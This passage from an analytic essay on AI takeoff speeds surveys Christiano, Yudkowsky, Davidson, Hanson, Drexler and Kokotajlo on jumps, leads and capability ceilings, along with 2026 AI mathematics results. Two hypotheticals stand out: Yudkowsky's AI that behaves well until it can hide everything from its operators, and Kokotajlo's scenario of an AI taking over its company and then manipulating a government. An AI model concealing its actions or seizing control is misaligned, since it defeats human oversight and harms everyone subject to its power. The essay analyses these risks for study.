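Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes next, so this is a slow takeoff, even though AI's share of the economy rises from about 1% to three quarters in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by only about 12% before then, so the takeoff would count as fast.

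Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will build weaker versions of any powerful AI first, and that these will already change the world. He expects AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably years earlier. Investors have a reason to fund the weaker version, because if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

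Human evolution seems to be a counterexample to the view that capability rises smoothly. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not built even a simple civilisation. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and he expects them to take each gain in usefulness as soon as they can get it.

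### Yudkowsky's thresholds

In 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay and objected to most of it. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have a large fraction of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced very little power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a small amount to existing AI methods, yet he thought it broke the trend in playing strength.

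He also thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson from evolution. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with few genetic changes. So there must be designs for minds where a small change brings many abilities at once, and AI developers might come across one too.

A third kind of threshold depends on the AI's situation, and it could make the AI's behaviour change suddenly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well, since they would still catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act against them immediately.

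Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, because regulators and slow-moving companies would keep AI out of most of the economy. On that view, Christiano's condition fails partly because of bureaucracy, which has nothing to do with how smoothly AI improves.

Defenders of the smooth view reply that jumps mostly happen in areas where few people have been trying to make progress. When many people compete to improve something, they find the easy gains early, so no large, easy gain remains. Nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a jump, are also less clear-cut than they seem. AI Impacts found an enormous jump in energy released per kilogram of explosive but no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

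Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that people can sell, and Yudkowsky's is strongest for abilities that nobody is measuring or that matter only when complete. The difference between chimpanzees and humans shows that a jump in general ability can happen, but it is a single case. Events so far fit Christiano's view of self-improvement better, since AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research before it could do the most important parts alone. There could still be a threshold ahead, for instance when AI research no longer needs people for any step.

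### A smooth model of a very fast takeoff

Davidson's 2023 model produces a takeoff that most people would call fast, even though it contains no sudden insight or hidden threshold. He assumed that an AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it. The main unknown is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20%. His estimates ranged from ten times as much to a billion times as much, and clustered around ten thousand times.

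Progress speeds up because better AI attracts more investment and does a growing share of the research on software and chips. The second effect becomes very strong as AI nears human level, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson roughly estimates that a developer that had just trained a human-level AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the computers it had used for training. The model allows for copies getting in one another's way and for work that AI can't speed up. Even so, Davidson's central estimate was about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, and another one to twelve months to reach superintelligence.

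Davidson's dates now look late. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034, and his central scenario had AI doing much of AI research by about 2040 and all cognitive tasks by 2043. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simpler model, listed in METR's *Notes*, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both milestones concern AI research alone, so they could come before AI can do every cognitive task, but they are still much earlier than Davidson's dates. His estimate of three years is harder to check, because we would need to know when AI could first readily do 20% of tasks.

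### How the scale decides what looks like a jump

The chess program Stockfish has improved steadily. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) puts its gain at about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with the hardware held fixed. Measured as odds against a fixed opponent, the same improvement is exponential, with the odds growing by a third each year. If someone started from an even match and fitted a straight line to the first five years of odds, an ordinary 50-point gain in the thirteenth year would look to them like sixteen years of progress in one.

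AI Impacts tries to avoid this mistake by deciding for each trend whether past progress was linear or exponential. The decision can greatly change the measured size of a jump. Warships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards vertical in the late 1860s, and if that is the right trend to extend, the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

Counting successes can make a smooth rise in capability look sudden. Suppose a chess program is 50 Elo points weaker than a rival that never improves, and no game ends in a draw. It wins 43% of single games but only about 6% of hundred-game matches. Two years later, after improving steadily at the usual rate, it is 50 points stronger than the rival and wins 57% of games but about 91% of matches.

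### The mathematics wave of 2026

Something similar may have happened in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. At the old rate, the same progress would have taken at least 34 years instead of half a year, so by the AI Impacts measure this is a moderate jump, of more than 33 years.

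AI systems' mathematical abilities had been rising for some time. In mid-2025 AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to answer ten research-level questions, and they solved over half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in a second round in June, four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems.

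By then AI had also begun to solve well-known open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the announcement shook the mathematical world. At the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each (Willison, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, 2026), but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

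On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made headway on about 9%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model proved that there are none above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8.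 On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four separate computer checks of the proof's 17 million lines, all of which finished without errors.

A weaker result did come first, as Christiano would expect, but only by about six weeks. Mathematicians had hardly absorbed the October result by then. Tim Santens, whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

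#### Could a smooth rise in ability have caused it?

A list of famous open problems is an unusual scale for measuring AI ability because mathematicians have already removed the problems they could solve. Suppose we could rate problems by difficulty, and that people have solved all the famous ones below 100, while the rest lie above 100, two to each point. An AI that starts at 60 and improves by ten points a year would solve none of the open problems in the first four years and twenty in the fifth. Its ability rises steadily, but the list doesn't show its early progress, just as faster planes didn't change the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross.

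Copying the model makes the rise even steeper. A human mathematician who became able to solve such problems would work on a few at a time, whereas OpenAI could run its model on thousands. The timing of publication also distorts the rise, because a company can save up its results and release hundreds on one day. This affects the October figure much more than a count over six months.

The successes were also too varied to come from one new trick, such as searching for counterexamples (single cases that refute a conjecture). Leech and colleagues find that counterexamples make up just 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that they make up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people achieved over the previous decade.

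So a smooth rise in ability is enough to explain the wave, but it is hard to prove that the rise was smooth. The two rounds of First Proof used different problems, and several of the most important results came from models that the public has never been able to test. Broader measures point to fast progress without a single leap. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Even steady growth at that rate can reach the public as a series of steps, because companies release models only every so often. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make each step larger, so that society loses the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

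### Discovery in other fields

METR's August note is a useful comparison because it came just before most of the wave. It looked for a change of slope in public records of discoveries in several fields, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. In mathematics it found only weak acceleration, and AI had helped to solve just three problems from the well-known lists it checked. Preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had found in June that scientific papers did not seem to contain more results each. Anyone who judged AI's mathematical ability by these totals that summer would have missed how close it was to solving many more problems.

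Other fields looked quite different, although researchers in all of them had access to much the same AI models:

| Field | Example | Change found by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic: 6 reported in 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Three problems from well-known lists solved with AI | Some acceleration |
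| Improving algorithms | Stockfish: still about 50 Elo points a year | No clear acceleration |

METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. People have spent heavily on using AI to look for security flaws, AI may be better suited to some kinds of problem than others, and AI companies may be keeping their improved algorithms secret. Another possible reason is a threshold effect. Old software contains many flaws that nobody had found, so an AI that becomes able to find them can report many at once. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, have been testing small improvements for years, and each new one adds only a little. This would explain the difference, but so would any of METR's reasons, and the public records aren't enough to distinguish between them.

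A jump in discoveries need not bring an equal jump in their effects. In the first half of 2026, the number of known security flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number known to have been used by attackers grew by 10%. That gap may close, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results in mathematics, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians, or other AI models, understand them well enough to apply them.

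## Whether one system or developer pulls ahead

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A graph of the best AI's mathematical ability could have looked much the same if only one of them had had AI of that quality, because such a graph doesn't show how far ahead the leader is.

The leader can be an AI system, a developer or a country. A single system may be far more capable than any other. A developer may be ahead of its rivals because it has many good systems, even if none is outstanding. A country may be ahead because all the best developers are based there, even if none of them leads the others. A system that pulls ahead normally puts its developer and country ahead too, unless it escapes their control or somebody steals it. A country's lead implies much less about any one company or system inside it.

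A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that caution or moral scruples might keep the holder from using it, and that an attempt could still fail through bad luck. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A decisive strategic advantage could produce a singleton, but so could a treaty among equals.

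### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. He expected one AI to end up far more intelligent than anything else and soon be able to build things that would take people decades, perhaps starting with custom proteins ordered over the internet. He remarked that most critics of this scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson agreed near the end of the debate, writing in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

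Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself and stays hidden until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. Engelbart's team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

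Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools helped people work but left the most important part, their brains, unchanged. He thought an AI that found a better way to store memories could rewrite itself to use it, and would then be better at finding the next improvement. He also denied that more minds can substitute for better ones, arguing that four chimpanzees do not equal one human and that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century.

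The two sides came closest to the source of their disagreement when Hanson divided an AI into architecture and content. Architecture is the basic design, which is hard to change piece by piece, and content is everything the system has accumulated in small, separable parts, such as facts, skills and habits of attention. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers use common standards that let them trade it, the whole industry might grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead. A project could get far ahead only by finding a series of powerful architectural insights that the others lacked.

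Hanson tried to estimate how many insights that would take. Twenty insights, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its ability by about a million, which he thought "nowhere near enough". He measured ability by something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI able to overpower it would need about ten billion times one person's capacity, and it would start far below that of one person. He put the total rise at over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his view. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

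Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could trade content. He thought that if two AIs of different designs each saw an apple for the first time, they would form concepts of it in what amounted to different languages, so it would be easier for each to learn from scratch. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many different designs and then converge. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

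Later developments have favoured Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits Hanson with seeing that human content would matter, since the most useful AI systems rely heavily on imitating human experts. Game-playing programs were an exception. The same commenter thinks the amount of earlier work people throw away would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Both observations seem right, and together they weaken Hanson's case for a shared rise. Much of the content came from human writing, which each developer could collect for itself, so AI could depend heavily on content without developers having to trade it.

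The argument depends less on speed than the scenario of an AI taking over in a week suggests. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a rise lasting two years would support his conclusions equally well. According to AISafety.info, he has since dropped another part of his original view and now thinks that people improving AI in the ordinary way may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement begins.

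### Hanson's fast and shared growth

Hanson compared AI to past revolutions but expected the next one to run much faster. In a 2008 magazine article that Econlib (2008) quotes, he calculated that if it followed the pattern of the last two, growth would speed up 60 to 250 times. The world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those two numbers actually gives three weeks to three months. People often remember him as expecting slow change, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, has him predicting gradual change in which people build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. That describes how he thought past revolutions worked.

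An earlier model shows where such growth could come from. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with an ordinary economy in which computers help workers but cannot replace them. Once machines can do any job that people do, the economy can manufacture its own labour, at a price that falls as computers get cheaper. The growth rate g is then

g = (a + sp) / (1 − b − s)

where a is the growth of general technology, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, b measures how much output depends on buildings, education and other capital, and s measures how much it depends on the work of computers. Hanson set a at 1% a year and b at 0.5, and had the price of computers halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. Before machines can replace workers, s is only 0.02, and a small extra term for population growth brings the total to 4.3% a year. Afterwards, computers take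 over labour's part as well, so s rises to 0.27. The top of the fraction becomes about five times as large and the bottom halves, so the economy grows at 45% a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson called these inputs conservative. When he raised the contributions of labour and capital by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months. When he kept some jobs for people, because customers might value being served by a human, the doubling time rose to 27 months.

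Nobody pulls ahead in this model because Hanson assumed a single economy in which anybody can buy machines at the market price. The model therefore shows that very fast growth doesn't require a leader, but it gives no reason to think that one won't emerge. Hanson's reasons for thinking so are in the debate, where he argued that information leaks much more easily than it used to. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry gave their pioneers smaller advantages because others could copy them.

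### Drexler's many services

Even if one developer is ahead, it may not have one dominant AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that AI will reach superintelligent performance as a large collection of services. Developing AI consists of many tasks, such as designing systems, testing them and studying how users respond. As AI takes over these tasks one by one, development speeds up, and the improved AI speeds it up further. This recursive improvement happens across the whole development process, so no system needs to rewrite itself.

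Drexler uses translation as an example. An excellent translator would need broad knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would not need to know how to design AI. A separate service could design AI, using far more computing power than a translation takes. Together, the services could still do anything, because that service could make an AI for any task that didn't yet have one.

Hanson reviewed Drexler's proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and distinguished it from his own argument. Hanson argues that a single discovery rarely puts one project far ahead, while Drexler argues that a system that does everything has no great advantage over many systems that each do one thing. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company with a secret breakthrough might apply it to a thousand narrow products, or many companies might each sell a single system that does everything.

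Drexler's critics mostly think that efficiency will favour large, unified systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to come first, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task from data had already beaten systems people had assembled from parts. Peter McCluskey thought that if people had to divide a project to cure cancer into narrow goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than if an agent worked alone. Hanson replied that people have long overestimated the advantages of size. Marx, for example, expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, but firms often find it cheaper to buy what they need than to make it themselves.

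The AI models of 2026 are evidence for the critics' view on breadth, since general-purpose models now write software, find security flaws and prove theorems. They fit Drexler's picture better in how they are made, because they come from a large development process that they have only partly taken over. His proposal doesn't settle whether one developer will pull ahead, because he describes automated research as compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. A single company could own every service in the collection.

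### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, with the second six months behind. At today's pace, the leader is half a year of progress ahead. Now suppose that AI research becomes ten times as fast once a developer reaches a certain point on the path. The leader speeds up first, and the follower does the same six months later. The leader stops at a ceiling after making as much further progress as would have taken 20 years at the old rate.

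| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's position, in years of progress | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | 20 (ceiling) | 15 | 5 |
| 27 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The follower is never more than six months behind, and the lead in calendar time doesn't change for two years, but the gap between what the two AIs can do on a given day grows tenfold. When the leader reaches the ceiling, the follower keeps improving and catches up within six months.

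A low ceiling would prevent most of this. If the ceiling were two more years' worth of progress away, the leader would reach it in under two and a half months, and the gap would peak at 2.3 years of progress. A leader with a temporary six-month advantage would also have to finish, within those six months, whatever would keep the follower from catching up, such as buying up scarce resources or sabotaging the other project.

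The example assumes that neither developer affects the other. In reality, a follower can shorten the lag by learning from the leader, and a leader can lengthen it by using its better AI to get things that the follower then can't have.

### What widens and narrows leads

During the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor is ahead of the rest, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Competitors end up further apart if they start with unequal resources, winning one round helps them win the next, or quality depends on a few crucial choices. They stay closer together if information leaks, they follow common standards, or they need to buy from one another. Adding competitors narrows the best one's lead over the second best but widens its lead over the average. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input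 to its next round, which he said he gave the most attention.

An AI developer can turn its output into input fastest by using its best model for its own research. It can do so before releasing the model, or without releasing it at all. Rivals then can't use the model in their own work or distil it (train a cheaper model to imitate its answers). But keeping a model in-house means giving up revenue, so a company that sells nothing may fall behind one that sells its best AI and spends the income on chips.

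Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. A rival may learn a training method or even steal a finished model, but it can run only as many copies of the model as its own chips allow, so a leader with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much AI labour. A large stock of chips also lets a developer try more experiments and train larger models, and the profits can pay for more chips. However, a developer that depends on outside chip-makers cannot stop them from selling to its rivals.

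Ideas spread between developers in several ways. Researchers publish them or take them to a new employer. Competitors may work out how a product functions by studying it, or learn that something is possible and stop wasting effort on the alternatives. A company can also release a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Spies and hackers may steal the weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on much of what the original model does without revealing how its developers made it, so it helps a follower catch up but may be less useful for overtaking.

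Whether leads grow as AI progress speeds up depends partly on which of these channels speed up too. A company that used AI researchers instead of people would have fewer employees who could leave and take secrets with them. But an AI could copy a method from a published hint in hours, instead of the months people might need. Theft could become easier or harder, since AI helps both attackers and defenders.

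### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019 Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, argued that one project could get far ahead even in a gradual takeoff, though many people who expect a gradual takeoff conclude otherwise. He granted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution, with gradual growth across many projects, but 10 to 100 times as fast. A 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would probably have let one country conquer the rest. Warships, for example, became obsolete so quickly that a few new ones could have beaten the world's combined fleets of 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long already, and one might keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its ideas.

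He also had an explanation for why no country had managed it in the nineteenth century. Britain tried to keep its new machines from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs had decades to get the designs out and could steal them from anywhere in the economy. An AI company would have far fewer secrets to guard, and only for a few years or months.

A few months later Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everybody's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000.

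The company could find the missing 2,700 ideas if it made all of its own progress. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. Now suppose the company finds only a tenth of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, which helps its rivals equally. At the faster pace, it would add about 100 secret ideas a year and need 27 years to find the missing 2,700.

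Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument supported nearly the opposite view. The more widely a takeoff is shared, the harder it is for anyone to keep a long lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, because research might be unevenly distributed even if the takeoff lasted several years. He guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start. He gave no calculation for that figure, which is the part of his revised argument that most needs one.

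Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo had set out to criticise, agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo thought this difference mattered less than it seemed, since small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a company's own AI taking over the company, which would then use advanced technology to gain control of the government through lobbying and manipulation.

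The comparison with past wars is also weak because military strength depends on the surrounding economy as well as on technology. If the Germany of 1939 had been moved back to 1910, its tanks and aircraft would soon have run short of fuel and parts, because it depended on trade and industries that did not exist yet. A leading AI company would similarly need chips, electricity and factories, many of which other people would control.

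Nuclear weapons also make a decisive advantage harder to get. A country trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy or disable almost all the rival's weapons before it could fire back. The guests on a podcast that Luisa Rodriguez summarises doubt that even much better AI could give a government enough confidence to try. The government couldn't rehearse the attack on the real target, and a 95% chance of success would leave a 5% risk of nuclear retaliation. They think cyberattacks on the links between leaders and their weapons are the most plausible route. Even a very large technological lead might therefore not be decisive if the weaker side could still do unacceptable damage.

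### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. This depends on the exponent r in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is now a country's output. If r is 1, every country with the same k grows at the same percentage rate, and their shares never change. If r is below 1, smaller economies grow faster and catch up. If r is above 1, the largest economy grows fastest and its share keeps rising.

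For example, take one country with an output of 1 and three others with 0.8 each. They do not trade or share technology, r is 2, and the leader's first doubling takes two years.

| Year | Leader | Each of the other three | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 3.5 | 8 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 3.75 | 16 | 3.2 | 63% |

The other three stay exactly one year behind the leader. They follow the same curve, but the curve gets steeper, so the one-year delay produces a growing difference in output. By year 3.75 the leader produces more than the other three combined, although it began with less than a third of the total.

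An exponent of 2 is high, and a lower one would make the shares shift more slowly. The outcome depends even more on the assumption that the countries stay separate. If the other three shared everything and grew as one economy, they would start with a combined output of 2.4, making them larger than the leader. They would reach an output of 16 in under a year and a half, long before the original leader. A leader that refuses to trade also gives up what the rest of the world could have supplied, which may include machines and materials it needs to keep growing.

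A limit on growth would change the result too. If doubling times could not fall below some minimum, the leader's growth would settle at a constant rate, the others would reach the same rate a year later, and their shares would then stop changing. If output had a ceiling, the others would reach it a year after the leader and catch up. The leader could keep its advantage only if it had used that year to take something the others could not get later. Hanson's list of factors includes this case, where a resource costs much less to claim and defend than it is worth. Land, mineral deposits and the best places to build power plants might qualify.

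### Leads in 2026

METR's figures are weak evidence that one developer has been pulling ahead. Anthropic's rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers. If both started at the same rate, Anthropic would gain on the field each year by what used to be half a year of progress. Flaws in the comparison may account for part of the difference.

Other evidence shows how fast followers can catch up. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came partly from the gain that OpenAI had got from reasoning models about a year earlier, so Anthropic was catching up rather than pulling away. In mathematics, OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and the full proof with Claude came about six weeks apart. That gap doesn't measure the distance between the companies, since the second result was much stronger and a mathematician guided the work.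 But if either company had been several years ahead, it would be odd for both to produce leading results on the same famous problem in the same autumn.

These comparisons are between developers in the same country. Between countries, a lead in ideas may be less secure than a lead in chips. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model's weights. China could run the AI almost immediately if it had the weights, but would first have to train its own model if it had only the method. In both cases, the number of AI researchers it could run would depend on how many chips it had.

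## How high capability can go

A follower can catch up once the leader reaches a ceiling, but people use that word for three different limits.

A method can have a limit that other methods don't share. Propellers work badly near the speed of sound, so the fastest propeller planes levelled off below it, and jets soon surpassed them. Any intelligence with fixed resources also has a limit. A given number of chips and supply of electricity can do only so many calculations a second, and at some point no better program could get more out of them. Intelligence can also achieve only so much in the world. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful ten-year-old, because a player can win only if the other makes a mistake.

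Weather forecasts are limited by the forecasting method, the computers that run it and the measurements it starts from. A better method on the same computers would help only up to a point. Even an ideal forecaster would depend on measurements, and small errors in them grow over time. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days.

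### Where the rise could stop

Ord lists six kinds of limit that could end a period of rapid self-improvement.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still has to run experiments, cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead, and loses at chess if it starts with too few pieces |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed more energy than the Sun provides would have to wait a long time for it |
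| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing than physics allows |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same chips |
| Training data | Nobody has written down everything that a good nurse notices about a patient |
| Earlier limits | The first self-improving AI may be good at tidying its own code but unable to find a new design |

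Limits on intelligence itself, or on intelligence per unit of resource, would apply to every AI. Other limits apply only to one way of building AI, and a different kind of chip, program or training might get past them. A slowdown in one method is therefore weak evidence of a limit on AI as a whole, although the slowdown could last for decades if nobody found a better method.

Self-improvement might stop well short of the limits of intelligence, and two intelligence explosions that began with different AIs might stop at different levels. Ord notes that people often imagine self-improvement reaching those limits, then predict how the resulting AI would behave by assuming that it knows everything or reasons perfectly.

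It is hard to see a ceiling coming. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is capability and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The table follows two AIs that both start at 1 and at first double every year, with ceilings a thousandfold apart.

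| Year | Capability with a ceiling of 1,000 | Capability with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 |

After five years the two differ by about 3%, too little for most tests of AI to detect. Knowing the ceiling that early requires other evidence, such as an argument from physics.

### Scores that run out and scores that don't

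A test score can reach its maximum while the AI still has plenty of room to improve. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A model that won every run could not score any higher at that difficulty, but a harder setting would show differences between models again.

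Scores with no maximum, such as METR's time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time), can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose any mistake ruins a task and mistakes are equally likely at every moment of the work.

| Mistakes per 1,000 hours of work | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 hours | 90% |
| 10 | 69 hours | 99% |
| 1 | 693 hours | 99.9% |
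| 0 | Infinite | 100% |

Raising an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks from 99.9% to 100% increases its time horizon from about 700 hours to infinity. Ord compares this to the infinity at the outer boundary of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that Schwarzschild's infinity came from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would come from the choice of scale. METR could not observe an infinite time horizon anyway, since its current tasks take people at most 16 hours.

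Even if a model had an infinite time horizon, another AI might be able to do much harder tasks, or the same ones with far less computing power. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. By that definition, a faultless model could still be rather unintelligent if it needed an enormous amount of practice to learn each new skill.

Effective compute has a similar weakness as a measure of ability. Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount of it would make current kinds of AI good at every intellectual task. Much of their recent progress came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on problems where a computer can check the answer. Their performance may level off on work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

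### The case that the ceiling is far above humans

Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that slow signals also limit a brain's size. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, so if a signal has to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimetres wide. A machine whose signals travel at the speed of light could be about 1,500 kilometres wide under the same time limit.

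Our ancestors began to build civilisations about as soon as they were able to, and evolution has had few generations since then to improve on human intelligence. Bostrom suspects that humans are close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. If so, there's no particular reason for human intelligence to be near the maximum possible.

Developers could copy an AI and speed it up even without a better design. Yudkowsky calculated in a 2008 essay that a mind running a million times as fast as a human's would live through a year every 31 seconds. Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, and a large, well-coordinated group of minds a collective superintelligence. Neither needs to have any single thought that a person could not have. He reserves "quality superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses human minds roughly as they surpass a chimpanzee's.

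Speed and copying are the more secure part of this case because they require only an AI about as able as a person and enough computers to run it. Quality is more speculative, though the difference between chimpanzees and humans is some evidence that better designs exist. The physical argument shows only that brains are far from the best possible use of matter and energy. Neural networks might never get close to that limit, and even an AI that did might find that many of its goals depended on other things, such as experiments that take just as long however fast it thinks.

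### Diminishing returns

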